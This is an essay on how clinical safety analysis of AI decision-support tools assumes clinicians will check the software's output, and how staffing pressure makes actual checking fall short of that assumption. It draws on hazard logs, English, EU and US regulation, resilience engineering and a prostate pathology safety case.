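# Work-as-imagined and work-as-done in the safety analysis of AI-supported clinical decisions

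## How safety analysis describes the clinician who uses an AI tool

AI decision support is software that uses machine learning to give a clinician a finding, a score, a draft or a recommendation, and leaves the decision to the clinician. Anyone judging whether such software is safe has to assume that a doctor or nurse will look at the output, compare it with what else they know about the patient, and overrule it when it is wrong. Safety researchers call the assumed version of a job work-as-imagined, and the version that actually happens work-as-done.

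The treatment of sepsis in intensive care illustrates the assumption. In sepsis, the body's disordered response to an infection damages its own organs. In septic shock, the severe form, intravenous fluid alone no longer keeps blood pressure up, so staff add vasopressors, which are drugs that raise it. More than 40% of these patients die in hospital, and doctors still disagree about the right balance of fluid and vasopressor. Researchers at Imperial College London built AI Clinician to advise on that balance, and *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) uses it as an example. The software reads 48 items from the patient's electronic record and recommends a broad dose range of fluid and of vasopressor for each four-hour window. At that time, its developers had worked only from past records, and no patient had received treatment on its advice. They planned for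 the software to recommend doses and the doctor in charge to decide, which is the usual arrangement.

The software has limitations that make it sensible to keep a doctor involved. The electronic record misses part of a patient's fluid balance, so the software may recommend more fluid for someone who is visibly overloaded with it. It may treat an implausible blood result as real when a doctor would attribute it to a spoiled sample. Its model also uses only the patient's present state, so it can recommend an abrupt change in vasopressor dose that goes against normal practice.

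Habli, Lawton and Porter saw a dilemma in this arrangement, because a doctor who works out the right treatment independently gets little from the software, while one who accepts its advice without doing so is no longer checking it. They may have overstated the dilemma, since a doctor can look for swollen legs or an implausible lab value without redoing the whole calculation. But safety then depends on what the doctor checks and whether there is time to check it, so nobody can establish that the software is safe without also establishing what the doctor does.

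### How a final decision becomes a risk control

A hazard is a situation that could lead to patient harm if it is not controlled. Hazard analysis is the systematic search for hazards, their causes, their effects and the measures that control them. These measures, called risk controls, make a hazard less likely or its effect less severe. Habli, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Development and piloting of a software tool to facilitate proactive hazard*, argue that a hazard should describe something clinical. They count a power failure as a cause of many hazards, and a late diagnosis or a wrong prescription as a hazard, because a clinician can say what harm might follow from it.

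The analysts record the hazards, their risk ratings and their controls in a hazard log, which they keep up to date. The entry below is an invented, simplified example for a tool like AI Clinician.

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A patient with septic shock in intensive care receives more intravenous fluid than is safe. |
| Cause | The software recommends more fluid because the electronic record gives an incomplete picture of the patient's fluid balance. |
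| Risk control | The clinician reviews the recommendation and makes the final decision. |
| Risk rating | Before the control: major severity, medium likelihood. After the control: major severity, low likelihood. |

"The clinician makes the final decision" is ordinarily a statement about responsibility, but in a hazard log it is used to lower a risk rating. The likelihood drops from medium to low although the software hasn't changed. This is justified only if the doctor sees the recommendation before the nurse changes the infusion, examines the patient as well as the screen, notices the swelling, and trusts that observation over the software. The log entry leaves out these steps. If one of them doesn't happen, say at four in the morning, the likelihood is medium again but the log still shows low.

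Engineers often draw such an entry as a bow-tie diagram, with causes on the left, the hazard in the middle and harm on the right. Controls sit on the lines between them. The doctor's review belongs on the left, where it stops a bad recommendation from leading to an inappropriate infusion. An analyst might add a control on the right, such as a member of staff who spots the fluid overload early and stops the infusion. The diagram then shows two separate barriers, but on a thinly staffed night the same tired person may be responsible for both.

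A log can hold this kind of detail. Habli, Jia and colleagues built a software toolset in which analysts must tie each specific hazard to a step in the patient's care and to a clinical setting, whose description can include its staffing level. They built it partly because an earlier review of English practice had found that hazards and controls were rarely specific to the system and the place of use. The NHS's own template has columns for "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls". Safehand, a consultancy that teaches more than 25 courses a year on the subject, reports in its *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* that people interpret the two terms in very different ways. For an AI tool, an analyst who treats a doctor's ordinary vigilance as an existing control can include it in the initial risk, and then nobody has to show that it works.

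The log in turn supplies evidence for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Writing a good safety case requires people to record assumptions they would otherwise leave unstated. For an AI tool, it is most important to record what they assume about the clinician who reads its output.

Research papers on clinical AI make the same assumption, usually in a single sentence near the end. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Prostate Cancer Diagnosis for Reduced Use of Immunohistochemistry* (2025) proposes using a model to identify when pathologists can skip an extra tissue stain, with the final decision "remaining under human oversight". Pathologists order that stain when they cannot tell from the ordinary slide whether it shows cancer. If they skip it on the model's advice, they can check the model only against the slide they already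 found ambiguous. The tool may still be safe, because the model kept its high accuracy on these slides and the researchers set its threshold to miss few cancers. But in these cases most of the safety would come from the model's accuracy rather than from the oversight.

### Work-as-imagined and work-as-done

The terms work-as-imagined and work-as-done come from outside medicine. Hollnagel (2017) explained them to readers in air traffic management in *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?* and traced the root of the idea to French ergonomics of the 1950s. Work-as-imagined is the set of assumptions, stated or unstated, that people hold about how work is or should be done. Work-as-done is how someone actually does the work, in a particular case or routinely. Imagining work is unavoidable. Designers do it when they lay out a screen, managers when they draw up a rota, and investigators when they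 decide after an accident what somebody should have done.

People also imagine their own work, as when a doctor plans a shift and finds by noon that the day has gone differently. Hollnagel calls this the egocentric form of work-as-imagined and thinks it fairly harmless, because the person who made the plan is there to notice the mismatch and correct it. The allocentric form concerns other people's work, at another time and place. People who imagine work this way get late, partial or outdated information about what happened, and have few chances to revise their ideas. The third line of the hazard-log entry is allocentric, because somebody in an office wrote it about a doctor they may never meet, on a ward whose staffing they do not control.

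Any description of work rests on assumptions about the conditions in which it is done. Hollnagel calls these assumed conditions the "World-as-Imagined". An analyst who writes "the clinician reviews the recommendation" assumes that the clinician is present, has the patient's other results to hand, and is not needed more urgently at the next bed. These assumptions can be wrong even when the analyst describes the review itself accurately.

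Neither work-as-imagined nor work-as-done is by definition correct or safe, and Hollnagel calls the question of which is right "misleading". Managers have traditionally favoured work-as-imagined, from the time-and-motion studies of early scientific management to present-day "lean" programmes, and so have treated every difference between the two as a deviation. Hollnagel leans the other way and holds that safety management must correspond to work-as-done. This is a claim about what analysts should study, and it does not make everything staff do acceptable. Work-as-done includes both the doctor who passes quickly over routine recommendations to spend longer with the sickest patient and the doctor who follows the software's recommendation to give more fluid to a patient who is already fluid-overloaded. To distinguish such cases, an analyst needs to know how often the software is wrong and what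 happens to the patient when it is.

Hollnagel also rejects rewriting the description to match the practice. Demands and resources keep changing, so the new description would soon be out of date too. His aim is to find out what shapes the work and to keep its variation within acceptable limits.

### The English standards

Two standards govern the clinical safety of health software in the English National Health Service (NHS). DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 applies to the hospitals, practices and other organisations that use the software. Under DCB0129, a manufacturer must run a proportionate risk management process, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer, an experienced clinician who leads this work. Both manufacturers and user organisations keep a hazard log and write a safety case report.

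According to the NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*, a manufacturer's safety case report lists the controls built into the product and any "transferred" controls, which the deploying organisation has to put in place. A clinician's review of an AI recommendation is naturally a transferred control, since no manufacturer can perform it. The manufacturer can therefore claim a lower risk rating based on a review that the hospital has to organise.

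Hospitals do not always do their part of the safety analysis. Habli, White and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Notion of Hazards for Health IT*, held three workshops in 2016 with 34 people, mostly clinicians and engineers, and then reviewed the safety case reports of 20 health IT systems. Hospitals commonly started from the manufacturer's hazard log, and many adopted it without the changes their own wards required. One participant described last-minute work by a single clinician, done as "a tick box exercise". The engineers were also more comfortable thinking about hazards that had not yet occurred, while the clinicians relied on problems they had already met. Clinicians have not yet met any problems with a new AI tool, so they may contribute least to the first version of the log, even though they know the work best. The study is ten years old and its participants were chosen for their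 expertise, so it does not establish how often this happens across the NHS, but it does show a plausible way for a manufacturer's picture of the clinician to become the hospital's official one.

The versions that still applied in September 2026, DCB0129 version 4.2 and DCB0160 version 3.2, date from 2018. NHS England lists DCB0129 as "Active" in its official register entry, *Clinical risk management* (2018). Both standards are under review, and a public consultation closed on 11 September 2026. NHS England accepts in the consultation's background paper, *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, that the standards do not adequately address the risks of AI. All 11 focus groups it held in 2025 identified AI governance as a gap. NHS England plans to publish a response to the consultation before it revises the standards.

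NHS England calls the standards mandatory on its consultation page, but the law still requires health and care bodies only to "have regard to" them. Parliament has since changed the underlying law so that a future version of the standards can require both those bodies and IT suppliers to comply.

### ISO 14971 and the EU AI Act

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks, also applies to software that counts as a medical device. The two English standards are based on its principles. The NHS guidance on digital regulation describes ISO 14971 as a process for finding and controlling hazards before they cause harm, and for recording each control and the risk that remains.

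The standard's 2019 edition requires a manufacturer to analyse both the intended use of a device and its reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use that the manufacturer did not intend but that results from readily predictable human behaviour. A doctor who accepts the software's recommendations unread at the end of a long shift fits that description, so the manufacturer cannot consider only an ideal reader. The word "misuse" still implies, however, that the imagined work is right and the doctor is deviating from it. The standard also ranks controls, with safe design first, protective measures in the device second, and information and training for users last, which is where telling clinicians to review the output belongs.

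Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or override its output, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. A provider can meet much of this requirement with a clear display, a warning and an override function. The hospital determines whether overseers have time for oversight, and another article of the Act requires organisations that deploy such systems to give their overseers training, authority and support.

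None of this applies to medical devices yet. The AI Act is in force, according to the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex, but its duties start in stages. In July 2026 the EU postponed several of them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. The new date for high-risk AI built into regulated products is 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The law firm Cobalt lists medical devices among those products.

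Article 14 may never apply directly to most of these devices. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a revision of the EU's medical device law (European Parliament, 2025). Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* reports that the proposal would move medical devices to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Under the amended wording in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), only a handful of articles apply to products listed there, and Article 14 is not one of them. The Commission could still bring back individual requirements through secondary legislation. During the negotiations over the July amendment, the European Parliament wanted to fold the AI rules into product law. The Council, which represents the member states, insisted on keeping both sets of rules and prevailed, according to MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter*.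 MedTech Europe, the industry's trade body, now sees the device law revision as the opportunity to reopen the matter.

### The American exemption

In the United States, whether software counts as a medical device depends partly on an assumption about the clinician who uses it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software that meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as diagnoses and single test results. It must support a health professional's decision or offer recommendations, without replacing or directing the professional's judgement. It must also let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

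*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets these criteria. This guidance, dated 29 January 2026, replaced a version issued three weeks earlier. The FDA lists it as final, but it is not binding. The agency recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by describing in plain language the software's inputs, how they built and validated the algorithm, and what is missing or uncertain in the patient's data. It adds that developers may in some cases need to test with users whether the explanation works.

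The FDA does not accept that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision can meet this criterion, because it considers the professional unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of the recommendation. It adds that automation bias grows when action is urgent. For example, software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test may be exempt from regulation, but the same software predicting an event within 24 hours may not. Similarly, a tool that sorts patients with chronic low back pain into care pathways may qualify, but one that does so for acute back pain after an injury remains a device. Products that fail the criterion are not banned but come under FDA oversight, as a system like AI Clinician almost certainly would.

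The principle is older than the 2026 text. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has moved the time limit from the third criterion to the fourth, with the same practical result. The agency has still not said when a decision counts as time-critical.

Even a precise definition of urgency would leave out staffing. In the FDA's examples, urgency comes from the patient's condition, such as a heart attack within a day or a fresh injury, but a staff shortage can make any decision hurried. One of the agency's examples of exempt software lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease, on the assumption that the professional has enough time and training to understand the underlying guidelines. That assumption fits a kidney specialist in a scheduled clinic but may not fit a temporary doctor covering three wards,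 even though the software, its intended use and its exemption are the same for both.

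## Why actual work departs from the description when staff are short

Long before hospitals used AI, researchers were explaining why people depart from the official description of their jobs, mostly by studying factories, power stations, shipping and air traffic control. Their explanations are theories based on field observation and accident investigation. They give a hazard analyst good reason to expect that a doctor on a short-staffed ward will check software less thoroughly than assumed in the hazard log, but they don't quantify the difference.

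### From the prescribed task to work-as-done

In post-war France, psychologists used aptitude tests to select adults for training courses. Ombredane, a neuropsychologist, and Faverge, a statistician, found that these tests did not correspond to real jobs. Their 1955 book *L'analyse du travail* separated what a task requires from how workers meet those requirements. *The French-speaking ergonomists' approach to work activity* (Daniellou, 2005) describes the book as the foundation of French-speaking ergonomics, which later contrasted "prescribed work" with "real work". Ombredane and Faverge also noticed that a task's requirements keep changing, and that workers have to find their own cues to follow the changes. For example, an intensive care doctor may decide which recommendations to question by how a patient looks from the end of the bed.

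The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Analysis of Activities, Tasks and Work Systems* (2011) gives several reasons why actual work departs from the description. Workers' strategies vary, conditions fluctuate, and chance events call for responses that nobody prescribed. The planner may also not have known the conditions in which people would do the task. Better information would help only with this last problem, so some departures would remain even if the planner were perfectly informed.

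The anthropologist Lucy Suchman reached a similar view in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), after filming people struggling with a photocopier that had a computerised help system. The designers had based the help on a plan of what users would do, and the machine could detect only a few of the users' actions. When users misread an instruction, it carried on as if they were following the plan. Suchman concluded that people use a plan as one resource for deciding what to do next, but it does not determine what they do.

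Sidney Dekker brought the contrast into resilience engineering, the study of how organisations keep working as conditions change. In a 2006 chapter, he treated a wide gap between how managers think operations run and how they actually run as a sign that the managers misjudge their risks. Hollnagel adds that planners are also short of time and have to rely on approximations. Staff shortages can therefore distort both the description of the work and the work itself. A hurried safety officer may copy an ideal description of the check into the hazard log, and a hurried doctor then cannot follow it.

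Steven Shorrock, a psychologist who works in aviation, distinguishes four varieties of work in *Whose Work is it Anyway?* (2019). He keeps work-as-done, limits work-as-imagined to ideas about other people's work, and adds work-as-prescribed, which is what rules, procedures and checklists require, and work-as-disclosed, which is what people say or write about the work. An NHS patient safety manager, writing for Patient Safety Learning, applies the scheme to the health service and quotes Shorrock as saying that the staffing and time assumed in written procedures are "often somewhat more optimal than those found in practice". If so, a procedure for checking AI output may be unrealistic even when all scheduled staff are present.

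*More Views from Elsewhere* (2017), a collection in the air traffic safety magazine *HindSight*, includes examples from clinicians. An intensive care doctor counted 2,184 policies, procedures and guidelines in his organisation. Of these, 28% were out of date, and nearly 19% had been opened fewer than five times, including by their own authors. A surgeon described how a supervisor based at a distant site writes the safety policy for an operating theatre's laser. Staff work around the impractical parts, then tell the visiting supervisor that they follow every rule. Similarly, a hazard analyst who asks doctors in a workshop whether they check each AI recommendation learns only what they disclose.

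A doctor could sincerely report checking every recommendation and be wrong. Another contributor to the collection describes anaesthetists who force too much air into patients' lungs during resuscitation. They know this is harmful but do not notice they are doing it, either at the time or afterwards. This counts against Hollnagel's view that people easily correct mistaken assumptions about their own work.

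### Time needed and time available

The ILO Encyclopaedia describes a measure of time pressure, the time a task needs divided by the time available. Pressure grows as the ratio approaches one, and above one there is too little time for the work. Some hospitals have used a similar calculation for nursing, a Canadian method called PRN 80. They list the care each patient needs, add up average times, and compare the staff required with the staff present. In a number of hospitals this revealed a staff shortage, and sometimes a difference between the tasks planned and those carried out.

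The same calculation applies to checking AI output. In this invented example, three doctors share 30 intensive care patients on a 12-hour night shift. A tool like AI Clinician, the sepsis software, issues one recommendation per patient every four hours. To check a recommendation properly, a doctor spends five minutes reading it, comparing it with the record and examining the patient. Each doctor has 660 minutes after breaks, and other work normally takes 480 of them. Then one doctor calls in sick, and the other two go from 10 patients each to 15. Their other work would now take 720 minutes each, but they postpone enough of it to reduce that to 570.

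| Per doctor, per shift | Three doctors | Two doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10 | 15 |
| Recommendations to check | 30 | 45 |
| Minutes needed for proper checks | 150 | 225 |
| Minutes left for checking | 180 | 90 |
| Time needed divided by time available | 0.83 | 2.5 |

One absence triples the ratio because it increases the number of checks and reduces the time left for them. Each doctor is now 135 minutes short. They could check 18 recommendations properly and let 27 through unread, or give all 45 two minutes each. Two minutes might be enough to read the screen and glance at the record, but not to examine the patient, which is how a doctor would notice swelling that isn't in the record. Working through the hour's break would allow only 12 more proper checks. The doctors could also take the time from other patients, or ignore the software and prescribe as they did before.

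These figures are averages, and the real pattern could be worse. If the tool issues recommendations for all patients at once, then even at full staffing a doctor has 50 minutes of checking to do every four hours, and the last patient's recommendation waits until the others have been checked.

In *The ETTO Principle* (2009), Hollnagel calls this kind of choice the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off, between the time and effort people spend preparing an activity and the time and effort they spend doing it. Nobody can maximise both, and an activity cannot be expected to succeed without a minimum of each. In the example, checking the recommendation is preparation and changing the infusion is the activity. According to *Principle 7. Trade-offs*, when demand rises or resources shrink, people save time in ways that include checking less and making faster decisions based on recognition and "gut feeling".

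Hollnagel points out in PSNet's *In Conversation With… Erik Hollnagel, PhD* (2019) that people sometimes have to be thorough now to be efficient later. A doctor who saves five minutes on a check may spend much longer treating the fluid overload that the check would have prevented.

People also justify such shortcuts to themselves with stock phrases, which Hollnagel collected as informal rules. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* lists several, including "It's been checked earlier by someone else" and "It'll be checked again later by someone else". Both are easy to believe about an AI recommendation. The doctor may assume that the hospital tested the software thoroughly, while the nurse who adjusts the infusion assumes that the doctor has reviewed the dose. The manufacturer may have claimed a low risk rating because a clinician would check the recommendation. Each assumption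 is reasonable, but together they can mean that nobody compares the recommendation with the patient.

The trade-off between efficiency and thoroughness is a weak predictor of what staff will do. A doctor with 45 recommendations to review might check only 18 properly or skim them all, and either choice trades thoroughness for efficiency. Because the principle fits both cases after the fact, an analyst still has to find out which one happens on the ward.

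### How a shortcut becomes normal

The trade-off describes a single shift. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied industrial risk, wanted to explain what happens over months and years. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he pictures work as movement within a space with three boundaries. The organisation fails economically beyond the first, and the workload becomes unacceptable beyond the second. The third is the boundary of acceptable performance, and crossing it may lead to an error or accident if people cannot undo the step.

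Inside this space, people try out different ways of working. Workers find out which methods take less effort and managers press for lower cost, and both pressures push work away from the first two boundaries and towards the third. Safety campaigns counter this only for as long as someone keeps them up. A staff shortage would strengthen the push towards the third boundary, because it brings the workload boundary closer.

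Rasmussen also explains why people may not notice the movement. Hazardous systems usually have several layers of defence, so breaching one has no immediate, visible effect. Whether one person's shortcut is safe then depends on shortcuts others have taken elsewhere. His example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. People responsible for the ship's design, its berths, passenger numbers and timetable had each made their own part of the operation cheaper or faster, and none of them could see how the decisions combined.

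A clinician's check of AI output is particularly prone to this kind of erosion. If the software is right 29 times out of 30, a doctor who skips the check saves five minutes each time, and in 29 of the 30 cases the patient gets the same treatment as if the doctor had done it. The doctor may learn nothing even from the thirtieth case, because the patient was already very ill and the harm may look like the disease. Experience on the ward therefore makes skipping the check seem safe, and increasingly so as the software improves. This reasoning extends Rasmussen's argument to a setting he did not study, and experiments on automation bias test parts of it more directly.

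Rasmussen was also sceptical of judging people by written instructions. Instructions usually cover one task in isolation, whereas a worker has several under way at once. Workers hardly ever follow rules to the letter, and civil servants can go on strike simply by doing so. He therefore thought that operators' violations often looked "quite rational" given their workload and time limits. A hazard log for an AI tool has the same weakness if it covers only one product, because the doctor may be checking the output of three.

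The French physician René Amalberti and colleagues adapted Rasmussen's idea to health care in 2006 to explain how deliberate departures from procedure take hold. Staff first depart from procedure in response to some pressure. The departure then becomes stable because it improves performance, suits the staff and rarely has serious consequences, so managers tolerate or even encourage it. Later it may fade, or grow until patients are harmed. The group thought that organisations could manage such violations but never eliminate them, and suggested relaxing some rules, strengthening control by colleagues and restraining dangerous individuals.

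A pharmacist writing in the HindSight collection notes that nurses are supposed to prepare an intravenous injection immediately before giving it, but when staff are short and patients are very ill, they may prepare doses in advance or put an unused dose aside for later. If these practices become routine, they could outlast the shortage. *Understanding procedural violations using Safety-I and Safety-II*, on community pharmacies, similarly cites a warning that routine violations can move work towards or across safety boundaries. A clinician's check of an AI recommendation may be harder to police than the preparation of an injection, because "the clinician reviews the recommendation" does not specify what a review consists of, so a doctor can shorten it from five minutes to ten seconds without breaking any rule.

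The evidence for drift comes largely from accidents. Besides Zeebrugge, Rasmussen cites court reports on the disasters at Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl. Investigators who start from a disaster will usually find earlier shortcuts, but nobody holds an inquiry into organisations that took similar shortcuts without a disaster. The cases therefore cannot show how often drift ends in harm. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reports a computer simulation that reproduces the behaviour he described. The simulation shows that his assumptions lead to drift, but not whether hospitals satisfy those assumptions or how fast they would drift.

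### Demand, capacity and the CARE model

Health researchers have tried to make these ideas observable on a ward. Anderson, Ross and colleagues (2016), in *Implementing resilience engineering for healthcare quality improvement using the CARE model*, define work-as-imagined as a planned match between demand and capacity. Demand includes the number of patients, how ill they are and the standards staff must meet. Capacity includes staff, equipment, training and procedures. When demand and capacity do not match, staff adapt, and in the model these adaptations are work-as-done.

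In one of the model's feedback loops, staff keep producing good results despite a shortage, and managers may conclude that the ward needs fewer people. In the invented example, if two doctors get through a few nights without an obvious incident, managers could use that to justify a two-doctor rota. In another loop, managers may write a successful adaptation into the official procedure, and staff will then adapt that too.

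*Understanding complex work using an extension of the resilience CARE model* (Sanford, Lavelle and colleagues, 2022) applies the model to a large London teaching hospital, where two researchers observed five wards for 88.5 hours between October 2018 and March 2019. The team recorded 365 mismatches between demand and capacity, about four an hour, and could link 212 of them to at least one adaptation. They categorised the mismatches as equipment, staffing, communication, space, process or workflow (meaning interruptions).

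For most kinds of mismatch, staff changed the process, usually how they did a task. But when the mismatch was a staffing gap, the most common response was for someone to take on work that was not their responsibility, as when a ward manager delivered meal trays. This complicates a risk control that names "the clinician", because on a short-staffed shift that person may be present but busy with somebody else's job. *The importance of understanding work-as-done* (2023) makes the related point that a worker who adapts to scarce resources can stay efficient while passing extra demands to people later in the process.

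Sanford and colleagues describe a ward round in which no computer was free, so a doctor wrote notes on paper to transcribe later. The senior doctor could not look up the patient's observations during the review and left a first-year doctor to do it afterwards. None of the cases they report involved AI decision support, but the lack of a computer would also have made an AI recommendation hard to check. The senior doctor, who was best able to judge it, would not have had the patient's data during the review.

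The study illustrates the CARE model more than it tests it. The team searched the field notes for the model's own categories, mismatches and adaptations, so the results could hardly have shown that those categories were wrong. *A qualitative study of organisational resilience in care homes in Scotland*, which also used the model, acknowledges that it presupposes that demand and capacity rarely match in full. The counts are still informative. A second researcher independently coded a quarter of the notes, and the two coders agreed on more than 90% of the main codes after discussing their disagreements. But the counts come from one hospital, and nobody can derive a rate of missed AI checks from four mismatches an hour.

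### When a departure helps the patient

Anderson and colleagues hold that no adaptation is right or wrong in itself, because one that works today may fail in slightly different circumstances. An anaesthetist in the HindSight collection describes a case where departing from procedure clearly makes sense. A patient with a burst abdominal aorta needs surgery at once, so the team shortens safety steps designed for planned operations. Investigators may criticise the team for the departure if the patient does badly, but often nobody records it if the patient survives.

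Sanford and colleagues found that the apparent effects of an adaptation were often mixed, though they did not measure patient outcomes. Paper notes kept the ward round moving, but they also delayed information for other staff and made the doctor write the same things twice. Whether this trade-off was worthwhile depends on what the other staff needed to know and how soon.

In the invented intensive care unit, such details can greatly affect how many serious errors get through. Suppose that one recommendation in 30 is seriously wrong and that a proper check catches four errors out of five. With three doctors on duty, each lets through about one serious error every five nights. With two on duty, a doctor who picks 18 of the 45 recommendations at random for a proper check lets through about one a night. If the doctor instead picks 18 that look suspicious, and those include four-fifths of the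 errors, the doctor lets through about one every two nights.

Each doctor leaves 27 recommendations unchecked, so both depart from the hazard log to the same extent, but one lets through nearly twice as many errors as the other. The theory gives good reason to expect unchecked recommendations on such a night, but finding out how many there are and which patients they concern requires studying the software and the ward.

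## What expert hazard analysis finds before and during deployment

Before a hospital starts using an AI tool, nobody has used it there, so the safety analysis must rely on people imagining its use. A small group, typically clinicians, engineers and a safety specialist, works through a description of the job and asks what could go wrong. Their method determines which questions they ask, and so how much they learn about the clinician.

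### Three methods and where they place the clinician

SHARD, short for Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design, adapts a technique from the chemical industry. The analysts map how information flows through a system and apply five guidewords to each flow: omission, commission, early, late and incorrect. For the flow from AI Clinician, the sepsis software, to the intensive care doctor, omission means that no recommendation arrives, and commission means that one arrives when none should have, perhaps for a patient without sepsis. A recommendation could also be early, arriving before the latest blood results, late, arriving after the doctor has changed the infusion, or incorrect, giving the wrong dose. The analysts then look for the causes of each dangerous deviation and for ways to control it. Because the doctor only receives information in this flow, the analysts must also apply the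 guidewords to the doctor's instruction to the nurse if they want to examine what the doctor does.

A bow-tie diagram shows a clinician's review as a box like any other control, so the review looks as reliable as a dose limit set in the software. The diagram helps people from different professions discuss whether the controls are adequate, but the analysts have to supply their own knowledge of how the clinician works.

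System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every part works as designed. Thomas, Kim and colleagues (2025) set out the steps in *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report*. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent, such as a patient's death, and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a control structure, which shows who or what directs each part of the system and what feedback they receive. For each control action, they ask whether harm could follow if someone fails to take it, takes it in the wrong circumstances or at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or continues it too long.

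An unsafe control action for AI Clinician might be "the doctor approves more fluid when the patient is already overloaded." The analysts then ask why a doctor would do that. The screen may not have shown that the fluid record was incomplete, or the doctor may have had 44 other recommendations to review. STPA treats the clinician as a decision-maker with reasons, and the same diagram can include the manager who sets the rota. The analysis still depends on a participant knowing those reasons.

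### The Paige safety case

Jia, Verrill and colleagues (2025), in *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis*, used SHARD and a bow-tie diagram to analyse Paige Prostate Suite at one of three NHS trusts trying it out. The software examines digital images of prostate biopsies. One module labels each slide as suspicious for cancer or not. On a suspicious slide, it marks the single point most likely to be cancer and displays a "tissue map" that fades out the areas it classifies as harmless. Another module estimates the Gleason score, a grade that normally runs from 6 to 10 and helps doctors choose a treatment. The seven authors included safety researchers, hospital pathology staff and two people from Paige, the manufacturer.

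They first mapped the work. A clinician takes the biopsies, the laboratory prepares and scans the slides, and the images go to both the pathologist and the software. The pathologist can click an "AI button" to see the software's output, then makes the diagnosis and sends it to the clinician.

A second map showed how the data moved. This hospital did not allow Paige to see patients' identities, so its IT staff removed them before sending the images and created a unique link to reconnect the results with the right patient. The other two trusts connected the software differently, one of them through daily exports to the cloud. The team warned that some arrangements could raise the risk of matching a slide with the wrong patient.

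The team used SHARD's guide words to identify eight hazards. "Omission" meant a missed cancer, "commission" a false alarm, and "late" a delayed output. "Incorrect" covered five ways in which the software could correctly flag a cancerous slide but get the details wrong. The team decided that "early" had no practical meaning.

| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Risk | Compared with the developer's hazard log |
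|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide with cancer not flagged | Low | Significant | Moderate | Unchanged |
| Benign slide flagged as cancer | Low | Significant | Moderate | Unchanged |
| Single point marks benign tissue | Low | Negligible | Minor | Reduced |
| Tissue map misses part of the cancer | Low | Minor | Minor | Defined more precisely |
| Tissue map includes benign tissue as well as the cancer | Medium | Minor | Moderate | Defined more precisely |
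| Tissue map shows only benign tissue | Low | Minor | Minor | Defined more precisely |
| Gleason score differs from the pathologist's | Medium | Moderate | Moderate | Defined more precisely |
| Delayed output | Low | Negligible | Minor | Unchanged |

The team gave missed prostate cancers and false diagnoses the highest severity, because a missed cancer can delay treatment and a false diagnosis can lead to an unnecessary repeat biopsy. An error on one slide often matters less, because the pathologist bases each patient's diagnosis on many slides. The team rated Gleason errors lower, partly because doctors also consider blood tests and the cancer's stage when choosing a treatment.

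Several of the hazards occurred during the trial. The software flagged a benign slide from a patient who had cancer in another sample. On another patient's slide, the marked point was benign and the cancer, 0.6 mm long, was elsewhere. The tissue map included that cancer along with some benign tissue. In a third case, the software gave a Gleason score of 8 and the pathologist reported 7.

The team then compared its findings with the hazard log from the software's development. Its analysis had split a general entry about wrong grading or measurement into four specific hazards. The risk from a misplaced point had fallen because the tissue map, which was missing from the version authorised in the United States, now showed the other suspicious areas. The hospital's privacy step had created a new way to mix up patients, which the unique link was meant to prevent. Jia and colleagues conclude that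 they identified new hazards that developers could not have found. Their comparison supports a more modest claim, since most of the changes define a known problem more precisely. The privacy step is the best example of something a manufacturer would struggle to foresee.

The safety case is a tree of claims. The top claim is that the hospital has sufficient controls for the risks of deployment. It divides into claims about groups of hazards and then into five detailed claims, for example that testing, instructions, training and extra tissue stains control the risk of a missed cancer. The published case does not yet include evidence for these five claims. The team marked them all "to be developed" because the evidence had to come from the wider evaluation and the hospital's safety staff.

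### What the safety case assumes about pathologists

For seven of the eight hazards, the listed controls include the instruction that "pathologists should make the final decision with the support from the tool". User training is a control for all eight. It can teach pathologists, for example, that the software may mark too much tissue when biopsy cores lie close together, which makes its tumour measurements wrong. A pathologist who knows this can check such slides more carefully if there is time.

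The invented hazard log for AI Clinician lowered the likelihood of harm from medium to low because the doctor makes the final decision. The Paige team instead rated how often the software would make each error, whether or not a pathologist caught it. The team justified this partly by asserting that clinicians are "highly effective at preventing harm from reaching patients", and acknowledged that it could not fully evaluate how well pathologists and the software worked together.

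The severity ratings, however, reintroduced assumptions about the pathologist. The team rated delayed output as negligible because pathologists can report without the AI. That is true if they have kept the skill and have time to spare. *Modern integrative prostate cancer diagnostics* describes a considerable rise in biopsy workload, and *Artificial intelligence in genitourinary pathology* puts the gain in reporting speed from AI at about 20%. If each case takes 20% less time with the software, and a department uses the time saved to take on 25% more cases, it can report only 80% of its caseload during an outage. A delay that was harmless during the trial could therefore create a backlog two years later, even if the software and the pathologists had not changed.

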